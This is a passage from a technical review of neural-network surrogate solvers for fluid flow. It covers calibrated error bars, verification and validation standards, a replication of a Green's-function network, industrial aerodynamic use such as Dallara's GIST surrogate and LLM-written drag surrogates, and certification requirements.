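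Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a different guarantee for small data sets. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, such as at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The program then uses a larger error as the margin than the standard rule does, so that no more than 5% of calibrations give less than 90% coverage. With 100 cases, it uses the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. These settings require at least 29 cases, because with fewer, even using the largest error as the margin does not give 95% confidence.

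The error bars are wider, but the coverage guarantee now applies to the one calibration the engineer has. The engineer can also use this method to calibrate the wings with separated flow as a separate group, which gives that group its own coverage guarantee but requires at least 29 separated flows.

### Calibrating on the residual

Gopakumar and colleagues remove the need for reference solutions by replacing the error with the residual, which a program can compute from the prediction alone. The program runs the network on 99 new inputs, computes the residuals with finite differences, and takes the 90th smallest as the margin. This takes little computation, so the number of cases no longer limits calibration.

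When the score is the residual, the guarantee is that the residual of the next prediction will be at most q with 90% probability. This gives no interval for the velocity, pressure or drag. Gopakumar and colleagues state this limit and describe converting residual bounds to bounds on physical quantities as a hard problem. The conversion would require something like a stability constant, which is enormous for turbulent flows.

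A network that always predicted a uniform wind, as if the wing were absent, would have zero residual in every case, so its margin would be zero and its coverage 100%. The error would show up only in the boundary condition at the wing. Gopakumar and colleagues leave boundary conditions out of their main tests but show that the same method can calibrate them separately.

The residual can still help set the width of error bars calibrated on real errors. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides each error by 1 + λ|R|, where R is the residual and λ a constant, so the bars widen where the network violates the equation. The guarantee then applies to the solution again, but calibration also requires reference solutions again. A theorem in an earlier version of the paper bounded the loss of coverage by the change in the input distribution alone. The corrected theorem also requires a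 condition on how the outputs depend on the inputs, which is difficult to check for a new kind of flow.

### Coverage outside the training range

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases. Recalibrating on new reference solutions can restore coverage without retraining the network, but it widens the error bars. In Gopakumar and colleagues' experiments on Navier-Stokes flow, coverage with ordinary conformal prediction was 95.6% inside the training range and 95.5% outside, where the ensemble's coverage was only 31%. The network's error was 35 times larger outside, and a constant margin can hardly cover the same share of errors after such a rise, so the researchers must have recalibrated on cases from the new range. This fits their statement that calibration and validation used the same range of conditions.

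Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, calibrated error bars for RANS flow around wing sections, using dropout for σ. They then kept the margin fixed and tested the error bars on Reynolds numbers and wing angles outside the range of a restricted training set. With a 90% target, coverage stayed between 90% and 94% for both velocity components and the pressure, and the dropout spread grew along with the errors.

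This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The calibration cases came from the full data set, which spans the whole range of conditions, so they probably included flows similar to the shifted ones. Jabbary and Ghanavati claim no guarantee for shifted flows, and in the Navier-Stokes test above the dropout spread grew far too little. *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025) also warns that learned error estimates may fail as the dynamics become more complex.

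A change of grid alone can reduce coverage to zero. Stent and Boullé calibrated Fourier operators for Darcy flow on coarse grids, with a target coverage of 90%, and then ran them directly on a finer grid. Coverage was zero for every coarse grid they tried. When they instead interpolated the coarse predictions onto the finer grid, coverage stayed near zero for coarse grids of up to 42 × 42 points and reached the target only at 84 × 84.

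Changing the predictions after calibration has a similar effect. When Jabbary and Ghanavati added a learned correction to one of their networks, the coverage for pressure fell from 86% to 78% because the correction made the pressure predictions less accurate. Recalibrating on the corrected fields raised it to 83%. These figures are rough because there were only 15 calibration cases and 15 test cases.

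### Error bars as an alarm

To flag predictions that may be bad, a program needs a score that varies from case to case, such as the spread of an ensemble or the size of the residual, rather than a constant margin. If the score is too high, the program discards the prediction and runs a classical solver.

Jabbary and Ghanavati used an ensemble of five transformers to test how well the residual and the spread of the ensemble's predictions identify the worst-predicted tenth of 200 wing flows. They measured how often a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, which would be 50% by chance. The result was 87% for the residual, 89% for the spread and 90.5% for the two combined.

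They do not give a miss rate, but one can estimate it. If the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that sends 10% of all cases to the classical solver misses about four in ten of the bad ones. To catch nine in ten, it would have to send about 35% of all cases. The bad cases it missed were probably the milder ones, since discarding the 10% of cases with the highest combined score removed 91% as much error as a perfect alarm would have. But judging by the averages, even the worst tenth of these flows had errors of only about 1%, so the test is weak evidence of how often the alarm would miss a gross failure.

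False alarms also limit the speed-up. If a fraction p of the cases goes to the classical solver, the network can make the work at most 1/p times faster. That limit is a factor of 10 if 10% of cases go back, and less than 3 if 35% do. The alarm itself can take little time to compute. In these tests the residual check took about a millisecond, compared with nearly 4 seconds for a prediction and 25 minutes on 16 processor cores for the original simulation. The spread takes longer because it requires running all five networks. Nobody has yet tested the complete procedure with this software, in which the hand-over to a classical solver is only a placeholder.

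Warnings of likely error matter most for unfamiliar flows, but their reliability varies on such flows. For a Fourier neural operator, the rank correlation between residual and error was 0.40 on familiar wing flows, 0.75 at new Reynolds numbers and 0.31 at new angles. In the Navier-Stokes test of Gopakumar and colleagues, a warning based on the ensemble's spread would have seriously underestimated the error, since the error bars missed about 69% of the values.

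*Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026) therefore recommends separately measuring how far a new input lies from the training inputs. For a Reynolds number or a wing angle, this can be as simple as checking whether the value lies inside the trained range. Distance is harder to define for a new shape, because a small change in a wing's outline can make the flow separate.

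## Verification and validation of a learned solver

Error bars calibrated on a classical solver's results show how far a network may be from that solver, but the solver can be wrong too. Engineers check solvers through verification and validation. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) defines verification as checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation as checking that they are the correct equations for the purpose. *Verification and Validation*, from the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, divides verification into code verification, which looks for programming mistakes and inconsistent approximations, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error of a result whose exact value is unknown.

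A network trained on simulations does not fit neatly into this scheme, and papers use the terms differently. Roohi uses "verification" for a comparison with the solver that produced the training data, whereas Wilke (2026), in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, uses "validation" for a comparison with a solver's results. A paper that reports a "validated" network may therefore contain no measurements.

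### Three errors in one drag coefficient

Suppose a wind tunnel gives a drag coefficient of 0.300 for a car. A RANS solver gives 0.312, and a surrogate trained on that solver gives 0.309. Suppose also that much finer meshes show that the exact solution of the RANS equations would give 0.308. If the measurement is exact, the errors are

- surrogate against solver: 0.309 − 0.312 = −0.003
- solver against the exact solution of its equations: 0.312 − 0.308 = +0.004
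- equations against the real flow: 0.308 − 0.300 = +0.008

The solver's value is 0.012 above the measurement and the surrogate's is 0.003 below the solver's, so the surrogate is off by +0.009. It is closer to the measurement than the solver it learned from only because its own error happens to cancel part of the solver's. On the next car, its error relative to the solver could be +0.003 instead. If the surrogate is equally often 0.003 above and below the solver, and the solver is always 0.012 too high, the surrogate's root-mean-square distance from the measurements is √(0.012² + 0.003²), or 0.0124, which is slightly worse than the solver's 0.012.

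More training data can reduce the first error, a finer mesh the second, and a better turbulence model the third. On this car, perfect training would move the surrogate's prediction from 0.309 to 0.312, further from the measured value.

Roohi sorts the evidence for learned surrogate models of thin gases into three levels. The first is agreement between the surrogate and the solver that generated its training data, and the second is agreement between that solver and experiments. The third is a direct comparison of the surrogate's predictions with experiments, preferably outside the training range. Most studies in his field stop at the first level, and he suggests calling their models "solver surrogates". The third level is hard to reach because experiments mostly measure totals, such as a force or a mass flow, while the surrogate predicts whole fields. The scatter in the measurements is also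 often about as large as the surrogate's error.

### The comparison in ASME V&V 20

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, gives a procedure for estimating the error of the equations even though no measurement is exact and the solver's numerical error is not known exactly.

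Let S be the simulated value, D the measured one and E = S − D. Then

E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

where δ_model is the error of the equations, δ_num the numerical error, δ_input the error from inputs such as a slightly wrong wind speed, and δ_D the measurement error. The engineer knows E and estimates a standard deviation u for each of the last three errors. If these errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is

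u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

and, for errors that follow a bell curve, δ_model lies within E ± 2u_val with 95% probability.

If u_num is 0.002, u_input is 0.003 and u_D is 0.004 for the car, then u_val is 0.0054, and the solver's E of 0.012 puts the model error between 0.001 and 0.023. The equations almost certainly overestimate the drag. With a poor wind tunnel, where u_D is 0.010, the interval would run from −0.009 to 0.033. It would include zero only because the experiment was too imprecise to reveal the error.

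The formula has no term for a surrogate, and ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026) lists no standard specifically for learned solvers. The natural extension is to add u_sur² under the square root, where u_sur is the typical difference between surrogate and solver on test cases. With u_sur = 0.003, u_val rises to 0.0062. The surrogate's E is 0.009, so the estimated range for the model error is −0.003 to 0.021. Because this range includes zero, the engineer can no longer tell whether the equations overestimate the drag, even though the surrogate agrees better with the wind tunnel than the solver does.

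At a point with measurements, the engineer can usually also run the solver and find the surrogate's error directly, so u_sur matters most where nobody runs the solver. An engineer may also want the total error of the surrogate's answer. Because that total includes the numerical and surrogate errors, only u_input and u_D remain as uncertainties, and the estimated total error is 0.009 ± 0.010.

V&V 20 covers one quantity under one set of conditions, and a companion standard combines several quantities or locations. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) calls the conditions with measurements the validation domain. A surrogate's training range may not match this domain. If the wind tunnel tests covered crosswind angles up to 10 degrees and the training simulations covered angles up to 20, a prediction at 15 degrees interpolates between simulations but extrapolates from the measurements.

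Sandia National Laboratories distinguishes uncertainties that "travel" with a model to new conditions, such as those from flawed equations, from those specific to the experiment. By this definition, a surrogate's error also travels, and it can grow sharply outside the training range.

### Tests that replace mesh refinement

Refining the mesh is the standard way to estimate a solver's numerical error, but a trained network usually gets no more accurate on a finer grid. The nearest equivalent is to train it on more and more simulations and check whether its predictions converge. Nobody knows in advance how fast they should converge, and at best they converge to the answer of the solver that produced the training data, including that solver's mesh error. A learned solver therefore needs several other tests.

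| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Independent reference solutions | Errors copied from the training solver |
| Exact or manufactured solutions | Errors that the available solvers share |
| Problems shifted as in the intended use | Failures outside the training range |
| Several training runs | A result that depended on luck |
| Errors in the quantity of interest and near walls | Errors that an average over the field hides |
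| Conservation checks | Mass, momentum or energy that appears from nowhere |
| Measurements | Physics missing from the equations |

An independent reference should come from a finer mesh or a different program, because a test on the training mesh cannot reveal the error that mesh introduces. Some references also contain random noise. The standard method for thin gases simulates a sample of molecules, so two runs of the same problem differ. If they differ by 3%, each is typically about 2% from the true average. A surrogate that matches a new run to within 1% was probably trained on something very similar. Roohi therefore recommends reporting the noise in the reference alongside the surrogate's error.

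To manufacture an exact solution, one chooses the answer first and works out the problem it solves. For −u″ = f with u = 0 at both ends of the unit interval, one can choose u = x²(1 − x). Differentiating twice gives f = 6x − 2, so a solver given this f must return 0.125 at the midpoint. A classical solver's error between mesh points should also shrink at the expected rate as the mesh gets finer. For a network, the test gives only a single error, which also includes the effect of extrapolation if f differs from the source terms used in training.

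Test problems that differ from the training data have to match the way engineers will use the surrogate. Roohi criticises random splits of closely spaced simulations because they mostly test whether a network can reconstruct near-duplicates. He recommends also withholding the extreme values of each parameter from training. In his group's work, errors on those values were routinely several times larger than errors inside the range.

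Huang and colleagues ask for at least three training runs from different random seeds, reported with confidence intervals. Three is a bare minimum, because with only three runs the 95% interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side.

Small errors in a field can become large errors in the quantity of interest. If air pushes back on the front of a car with 100 newtons and forward on its rear with 80, the net drag is 20 newtons. A surrogate that overestimates the front force by 1% and underestimates the rear force by 1% gives 101 − 79.2 = 21.8 newtons, an error of 9%. The error next to the surface needs a separate check because it affects the friction. In a gas with shocks, users also need to know whether the shocks are in the right place.

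For conservation and similar properties, Roohi wants every paper to state whether the network's design guarantees the property, a penalty in the loss encourages it, or the researchers only checked it afterwards. In all three cases, he wants the paper to include the results of such a check.

Measurements count as validation only if nobody used them to adjust the model. For example, flows of thin gases depend strongly on how molecules rebound from a surface, which is often poorly known. If someone tunes the rebound behavior until the simulation matches the experiment, the agreement is no longer an independent test.

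### The ladder of evidence

In their review, Huang and colleagues arrange evidence about a solver's predictions on a ladder with five rungs:

- P0: a low training loss or residual.
- P1: a low error against an independent reference, on problems like those in training.
- P2: a low error on problems shifted in the way the intended use requires.
- P3: an advantage over a well-tuned classical or reduced-order solver, at equal accuracy and with all costs counted.
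- P4: good performance inside the real workflow, with error control or a classical fallback.

Their central claim, the non-transferability principle, is that evidence on one rung of the ladder does not establish a claim on a higher one. Claims about a solver's structure, such as that it conserves mass, are outside the ladder. They need a direct test because accurate predictions cannot establish them.

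Huang and colleagues assess each claim in a paper separately. They grade the quality of the evidence from Strong to Red Flag, then separately judge whether the evidence supports the claim. A careful experiment with a negative result can therefore be Strong evidence that a claim is "Not supported".

Huang and colleagues consider the accuracy claim in the original Fourier operator paper supported at P1. Tests on finer grids support the mathematical claim that the network can run on any grid. They do not establish accuracy in use, because every test input came from the same random procedure as the training inputs. Huang and colleagues also found that the paper's text overstates one of its results. It describes the network's error on Darcy flow as nearly ten times lower than that of a reduced-basis method, but the paper's table lists errors of about 1% for the network and 2.5% for the reduced-basis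 method, a factor of 2.3 to 2.6.

According to the review, solvers tend to fail where the number papers usually report differs from the one a user needs. The first three columns of the table below follow the review's list, and the last gives a case where the two numbers disagreed.

| Type of solver or claim | Usually reported | Needed | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINN | Training residual | Error of the solution and at the boundary | A tiny residual with a cylinder drag below 0.3 instead of 1.53 |
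| Neural operator | Error on familiar problems | Error on the problems in use | 1.1% at the trained Reynolds number, 46.7% at ten times that value |
| Rollout | One-step error | Long-run stability and statistics | The U-Net that ran longest had the largest one-step error |
| Learned iterative solver | Change per cycle | Residual of the equation | HINTS almost stopped changing with a residual of about 10 |
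| Speed | Time per use | Total time, including data and training | 440 times faster per use, 1.5 times faster overall |
| Interpretable network | Prediction error | Validity of the learned structure | The Green's-function network below |

### A replication of a Green's-function network

The Green's function G(x, y) of a heat problem gives the temperature at x that a unit heat source at y produces. If the boundary temperature is zero, the solution for any source f is

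u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy

For the steady heat equation with constant conductivity, G is symmetric, so a source at y warms x as much as the same source at x would warm y. G is also zero when either point is on the boundary. In 2025 Gu and colleagues published a network that learns such a function, called its kernel, and computes solutions from it. They claimed better accuracy than other networks and a kernel that people can interpret.

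Huang and colleagues retrained this network on all five original problems, using the original architectures and evaluation code, with three random seeds. The table gives root-mean-square errors, converted from the mean squared errors in the review. The last column shows the error Gu and colleagues reported for a rival network. Huang and colleagues couldn't retrain the rival networks because the code for those networks was not public.

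| Problem | Reported error | Replicated error | Ratio | Rival, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat sink, 3D | 0.0051 | 0.033 | 6.3 | 0.025 |
| Plate | 0.023 | 0.031 | 1.4 | 0.054 |
| Pipe | 0.022 | 0.036 | 1.7 | 0.046 |
| Stokes flow, one velocity component | 0.024 | 0.037 | 1.5 | 0.047 |
| Thin slab | 0.019 | 0.0010 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The network did not outperform the competing method on the heat sink, but it still outperformed it on the plate, the pipe and Stokes flow. The very low error on the slab came from a set-up mistake. The mesh was in units of 1 while the data were in millimetres, so the heat source vanished and the network only had to interpolate the boundary temperatures.

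Huang and colleagues also wrote their own finite-element solver for the heat sink. It matched the stored reference solutions to within 0.0024% on average, so the reference data were sound. But it also showed that the problem was easier than it looked. The heat sink's walls are so thin that every interior mesh point is within about 2 millimetres of a surface with a prescribed temperature, so the source inside has almost no effect on the solution.

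The finite-element solver took 4.35 milliseconds per problem. The network took 2.8 milliseconds, but converting each new problem into the form the network needs took another 25, so it was slower overall and could never make up for its 6.9 hours of training. Even without the conversion, it would have taken about 16 million uses to save as much time as the training took. The problem has only 47 unknowns, and Huang and colleagues do not rule out that a network could save time on problems that take a classical solver much longer.

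Most of the shifted tests barely changed the error on the heat sink. Noise of up to 5% in the inputs had no visible effect. Using a mesh with six times as many interior points or changing the average boundary temperature raised the mean squared error by no more than 4%. This problem makes such robustness easier to achieve, because the source hardly affects the solution and the solution depends linearly on the boundary values.

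Making the variations in boundary temperature four times as large raised the mean squared error 16-fold. The root-mean-square error therefore rose fourfold, in proportion to the variations, as it would for any linear network. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure of the network, but it shows only that absolute errors grow with the size of the variations.

The test of the kernel is the most informative part of the replication. Because the source had vanished in the slab problem, Huang and colleagues built a new one, a box with a heat source and zero temperature on every face. There the network's predictions come entirely from its kernel. The mean squared error was about 10⁻⁷, and the kernel reproduced solutions to within about 5%. Yet the kernel was not a Green's function:

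- Its asymmetry was 18%, where a true Green's function has none.
- It differed by 30% from the exact Green's function of the finite-element equations, even after rescaling to the best fit.
- Its largest value with one point on the boundary was about as large as its largest value inside, where a true Green's function is zero.

The last comparison uses the worst case in a thin box, where every point is close to the top or bottom, so it makes the kernel look worse than it is over most of the region. The other two results do not depend on that choice.

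A wrong kernel can give accurate predictions because training tests it only on the sources in the training set. Take a rod with two interior points. In suitable units, heating one point warms that point by 2/3 and the other by 1/3. Suppose every training example heats both points equally, so that both warm by 1. A kernel would fit these data perfectly even if it attributed all the warming at both points to the first source and none to the second. It would then predict no warming when only the second point is heated. An engineer who used it to place a heater would be misled, even though its test error was zero.

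Roohi describes a similar case in a thin gas, where heat can flow from a cold region to a hot one. His group found models that reproduce this effect but get the statistics of the molecules' motion demonstrably wrong, although some researchers treat a model that reproduces the effect as faithful to that motion.

### Objections to the ladder

The grades are expert judgement. Huang and colleagues adapted their scheme from GRADE, which doctors use to rate medical evidence, but have not measured whether independent reviewers would give the same grades. They call the grades illustrative and expect disagreement on borderline cases. One such case is the speed claim in the Fourier operator paper, whose evidence they rate between Weak and Red Flag because the headline figure leaves out 12 hours of preparation. A more lenient reviewer could point out that the same paper reports those 12 hours and includes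 them in its inverse problem.

For two of the three case studies, on the original papers on PINNs and the Fourier operator, Huang and colleagues also ran no new experiments and only checked what the papers reported. The PINN paper presented a proof of concept, and its low grade for efficiency mostly reflects a comparison that was not among its aims. The third, a replication of the Green's-function network, is much stronger evidence, but it does not fully meet the review's own checklist because the team did not record the exact version of the original code or some of the software versions.

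The order of the rungs is also debatable. P2 concerns accuracy on new problems and P3 mostly concerns the computation required, so a user whose problems all resemble the training set may need P3 without P2. A network that supplies only the first guess for an iterative solver can work safely in practice even if its guesses are poor on unfamiliar problems. And for some equations, a bound on the residual over the whole region proves that the solution is accurate, so P0 can sometimes establish more than the principle allows.

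These objections weaken the ladder as a ranking, but the principle is still a good guide to reading papers, since each gap in the table above has misled someone. A more serious weakness for engineers is that no rung requires a measurement, because the independent reference at P1 can be a finely resolved simulation instead of an experiment. A surrogate could therefore reach the top rung even if the workflow's turbulence model gives the wrong drag and the classical fallback has the same error.

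## Engineering use and certification

The evidence an engineer needs before relying on a surrogate depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A poor drag estimate for an early sketch may waste a few hours of work, while the same error in an aircraft's safety case could lead to deaths.

| Use | Tolerable error | What catches a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking early designs | Large, if it is similar for all designs | A classical solver run on the finalists |
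| Optimisation | Smaller than the improvement sought, everywhere the optimiser can go | Classical runs during and after the search |
| Real-time control | Small enough for feedback to correct | Sensors and a simpler backup controller |
| Monitoring | Smaller than the change a fault would cause | Other instruments and inspections |
| Evidence of safety | Small compared with the safety margin, with a defensible limit | Physical tests before approval, and possibly nothing afterwards |

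In control, repeated measurements let the controller correct for the surrogate's errors. Suppose a turbine is 50 degrees too hot, and a surrogate predicts that each extra 1% of cooling air lowers the temperature by 10 degrees. The controller adds 5%. If the true effect is 8 degrees, the turbine is still 10 degrees too hot, and the next correction reduces this to 2. But if the true effect is 25 degrees, the first correction makes the turbine 75 degrees too cold and the second makes it 112 degrees too hot. The controller in this example works well despite a 20% error, but it becomes unstable if the true effect is more than twice the predicted one.

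*Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) states that assessing a surrogate's reliability depends heavily on the problem. No single error limit can therefore serve for all of these uses.

### Why a good ranking can be enough

Suppose two cars have drag coefficients of 0.300 and 0.295, and a surrogate predicts 0.320 and 0.314. Both predictions are about 0.02 too high, but they still rank the cars correctly. An error that all designs share cancels in a comparison, so only the part of the error that differs between designs can change the ranking.

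If that part has a standard deviation of 0.003 and is independent for each design, the surrogate picks the better of two designs 88% of the time when they differ by 0.005, but only 59% of the time, little better than chance, when they differ by 0.001.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction*, had language models write and repeatedly revise programs that train surrogate models to predict drag. The work comes from the Chinese technology company Baidu and a vehicle engineering team, IAT. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the surrogates correctly predicted which of two designs had more drag in 91.8% of cases, although their mean error in the drag coefficient was 0.028. With GPT-5.2, the mean error was slightly lower, 0.026, but the surrogates ranked the two designs correctly in only 86.7% of cases.

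A drag coefficient error of 0.028 is large for a car. Mercedes-Benz estimates that lowering the coefficient by 0.01 adds about 2.5% to an electric car's long-distance range, according to *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026). These surrogates would therefore predict range poorly, even if their predictions usually show which shape is better.

In the run that Ren and colleagues analyse in detail, the first big improvement came when the program began to penalise pairs of designs in the wrong order. A standard loss of this kind is

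log(1 + exp(−s(ĉ_A − ĉ_B)))

where ĉ_A and ĉ_B are the predicted drag values, suitably scaled, and s is 1 if design A truly has more drag and −1 if it has less. Adding the same error to both predictions leaves this loss unchanged, so training can concentrate on the differences.

The 91.8% is hard to interpret because Ren and colleagues report neither the size of their data set nor how much the paired designs differed. The root-mean-square error was 0.035, and independent errors of that size would hide the difference between most pairs of similar cars. Either the surrogates' errors were largely the same for both designs in a pair, or the designs in many pairs were easy to tell apart.

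### Screening with a surrogate and checking with a solver

Ren and colleagues recommend a workflow they call "screen-and-escalate":

1. Engineers generate a large batch of designs, and the surrogate predicts the drag of each one together with an uncertainty.
2. Designs with an uncertain prediction, or a shape unlike those in the training data, go to a classical solver.
3. A few of the best-ranked designs also go to the solver for confirmation.
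4. The solver's results join the training data for the next version of the surrogate.

Final approval still rests on a detailed simulation or a wind tunnel test. If the surrogate screens 1,000 designs and the solver checks only the 10% that are doubtful and 20 finalists from the rest, the solver runs 120 times instead of 1,000. This count excludes the simulations needed to train the surrogate.

A team can save more than computing time. Ren and colleagues estimate that repairing the geometry for one simulation takes 2 to 8 hours, building the mesh 4 to 24 hours, and getting the solver to converge 12 to 48 hours. A job may also wait 6 to 36 hours for a free computer. A surrogate that needs the same clean mesh as the solver leaves much of this delay in place.

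The workflow catches bad designs that the surrogate ranks near the top, because the solver then checks them, but it misses good designs ranked near the bottom, because nobody looks at them again. One remedy is to run the solver on a random sample of the rejects. If all the designs in a sample of 29 turn out to deserve rejection, the team can be 95% confident that the surrogate was wrong about fewer than 10% of the rejects.

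Ren and colleagues trust a surrogate more for small adjustments, such as changing a spoiler's angle by a few degrees, than for a new underbody, where they want a solver to check every promising design. They also advise starting in "shadow mode", in which engineers record the surrogate's predictions but don't act on them. They write that with a mature deployment, engineers can narrow a batch of designs to a shortlist in hours instead of weeks, but they give no measurements from a vehicle programme to support this.

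### How optimisation finds a surrogate's errors

A designer who picks the best of many predictions tends to pick one with a favourable error. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true drag coefficient of 0.300, and the surrogate's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.003. The lowest prediction will be about 0.290 on average. By the Mercedes-Benz estimate, this apparent reduction of 0.010 would be worth 2.5% more range, but it comes entirely from the surrogate's errors.

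If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.003, the winning design appears about 0.014 better than average, but only half of that gain is real. Searching more designs increases the apparent gain, and still only half of it is real. The surrogate's test error can be accurate despite this, because it is an average over typical designs, and the winning design is not typical.

An optimiser that proposes its own designs can do worse, because it can leave the range the surrogate was trained on. In a race-car study described below, downforce rises steeply with the angle of the rear diffuser, the upward-sloping duct under the back of the car, then levels off at about 2 degrees. A surrogate trained only on smaller angles would learn the steep rise but not the levelling off. An optimiser could then follow the predicted rise to an angle that adds drag but almost no downforce.

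The direct test is to run the original solver on the designs the search produces. *Condition-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network for Aerodynamic Configuration Design of Commercial Aircraft* (2026) did this for 3,500 aircraft shapes proposed by a network guided by surrogates. It compared the predicted lift, drag and pitching moment with results from VSPAERO, a fast aerodynamics program, and concluded that the surrogates remained useful. This is a good check on exploitation, but VSPAERO simplifies the flow heavily, so agreement with it is little evidence that the surrogates are accurate for separated or turbulent flow.

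Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting how far each search may move before they check the result with the solver and retrain the surrogate. They can also add a multiple of the estimated uncertainty to the predicted drag, so that the search selects an uncertain design only if its predicted drag is much lower. *NeuralFoil* (2025), a tool for analysing wing sections, supplies a confidence value with each answer, and this value drops in difficult regions, such as beyond the angle at which a wing stalls. The penalty helps only where the estimated uncertainty rises with the error, which ensembles and dropout do not guarantee on unfamiliar flows.

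### Results from industry

*Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed industrial example. IBM Research and the Italian race-car maker Dallara trained a network called GIST on RANS simulations of a simplified Le Mans prototype. Dallara's engineers built the simulations and checked each one against the trends they expected. The data set has 625 simulations but covers only about 104 car shapes, because it includes each shape at six combinations of ride height, tilt and steering.

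The thin parts of race cars are difficult for many surrogates. Two points on opposite faces of a wing may be millimetres apart and have very different pressures. A network that treats the surface as a cloud of points can confuse the two points. GIST uses the connections in the mesh, along which they are far apart.

| Network | Drag error | Downforce error |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the Fourier operator | 4.0% | 3.6% |
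| Transolver | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| GAOT, another transformer | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| GIST | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Before the test, Dallara set two limits on the drag error of each part, one for exploring designs and a stricter one for replacing the solver in some phases of design. GIST met the first limit on all 20 parts and the second on 18. Because the limits were set in advance, this is stronger evidence than a low average error alone, but they are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

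The developers measured these errors themselves, against Dallara's RANS results. They do not say how they split the simulations between training and testing. If they split them at random, most test shapes also appeared in training under other driving conditions, and the error on a new shape could be higher. GIST also smoothed out the steepest pressure changes, including those under a vortex on the front splitter. The developers plan to correct the surrogate with wind tunnel and track data but have not yet done so.

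In the same study, GIST predicted drag and downforce over the whole range of diffuser angles in seconds, and its curves stayed close to the solver's. Both sets of curves put the best angle between 1 and 2 degrees. The comparison included one angle, 4 degrees, that was outside the training data. But a full-car simulation typically takes thousands of core-hours, so running the 625 simulations probably took more than a million core-hours.

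Independent groups of passenger-car researchers can test their surrogates on the same shapes using public data such as DrivAerML, a set of detailed simulations of systematically varied versions of one reference car. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) points out that most studies still report only average errors and similar scores, from which an engineer cannot judge how far to trust a particular prediction.

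A manufacturer also has to adapt its surrogate to each new type of car. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay* calls reducing the number of new simulations a key challenge. Retraining can make a network worse on the cars it already learned. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026) therefore reports errors on both the old and the new data sets.

Work on gas turbines is less advanced. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Industrial Gas Turbines* (Sophiya, Bruni and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the University of Lincoln and Siemens Energy, describes this use of PINNs as still in its early stages. In one study it covers, PINNs solved the RANS equations from boundary data alone, but their accuracy changed noticeably as the Reynolds number rose. In another, PINNs predicted velocity and pressure well in high-speed flow but made larger errors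 in density because of jumps in the solution.

### What the rules require

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) contains 43 requirements. They are binding only where a programme or contract cites them, although NASA highly recommends the standard for critical decisions. To decide how strictly to apply the requirements, the standard suggests rating, from 1 to 5, how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the simulation.

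A decision that could cause severe injury has a consequence rating of 4. If a simulation is the only evidence, its influence is 5, and the project is a clear candidate for following the whole standard. If ample tests of the real system are available, the simulation's influence is 1, and the decision gives no reason to follow the full standard. The same surrogate can therefore need very different amounts of evidence in two projects.

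The standard also grades a simulation's validation from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 requires agreement with data from the real system in a representative environment, and a 4 requires agreement with data from the system in its real operating environment. A surrogate compared only with a solver cannot reach either grade, however small its error.

NASA (2026) addresses learned models in the handbook that accompanies the standard. A surrogate built with machine learning and used for critical decisions has to go through the same evaluation of credibility and risk as any other model. The handbook adds that such a surrogate takes on all the assumptions and limitations of the simulation behind it and adds its own. It asks for validation data independent of the training data, and suggests showing that the training data

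- are sufficient to fit every parameter of the network with the confidence the use requires;
- include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones;
- do not contain coincidental patterns that the network could learn;
- are not so clean that the network fails on noisy real inputs.

The first item would be hard for many neural operators to meet, because they have millions of parameters and learn from a few hundred or a few thousand simulations.

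The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA has also published guidance for machine learning that assists or works with people, and in September 2026 it listed a proposed new issue of that guidance among its current work (EASA, 2026).

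A surrogate that a manufacturer uses to design an aircraft raises a different question from AI that operates in the aircraft. The surrogate matters to a regulator when the manufacturer submits the surrogate's predictions as evidence that the aircraft meets the rules. EASA's summary of its first proposal does not mention this use.

No published research appears to describe a regulator accepting a learned flow solver's results as certification evidence. Manufacturers rarely publish their certification files, so an unpublished case is possible. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) addresses metal fatigue, a neighbouring field, and "certifiable" in its title describes an aim, not an approval. Ren and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their surrogates can replace detailed simulation for certification.

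A subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is developing a framework for judging the credibility of machine-learned models, according to *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. This is difficult partly because a single framework would have to cover models from a wide range of fields.

### Which solver for which problem

In their October 2026 review, Huang and colleagues make recommendations by type of problem. A high-confidence recommendation requires either strong evidence from at least two families of equations or mature theory together with benchmark results. Low confidence usually means that the evidence comes from narrow benchmarks or leaves out costs.

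| Problem | Default choice | Role for a learned solver | Confidence in the learned solver |
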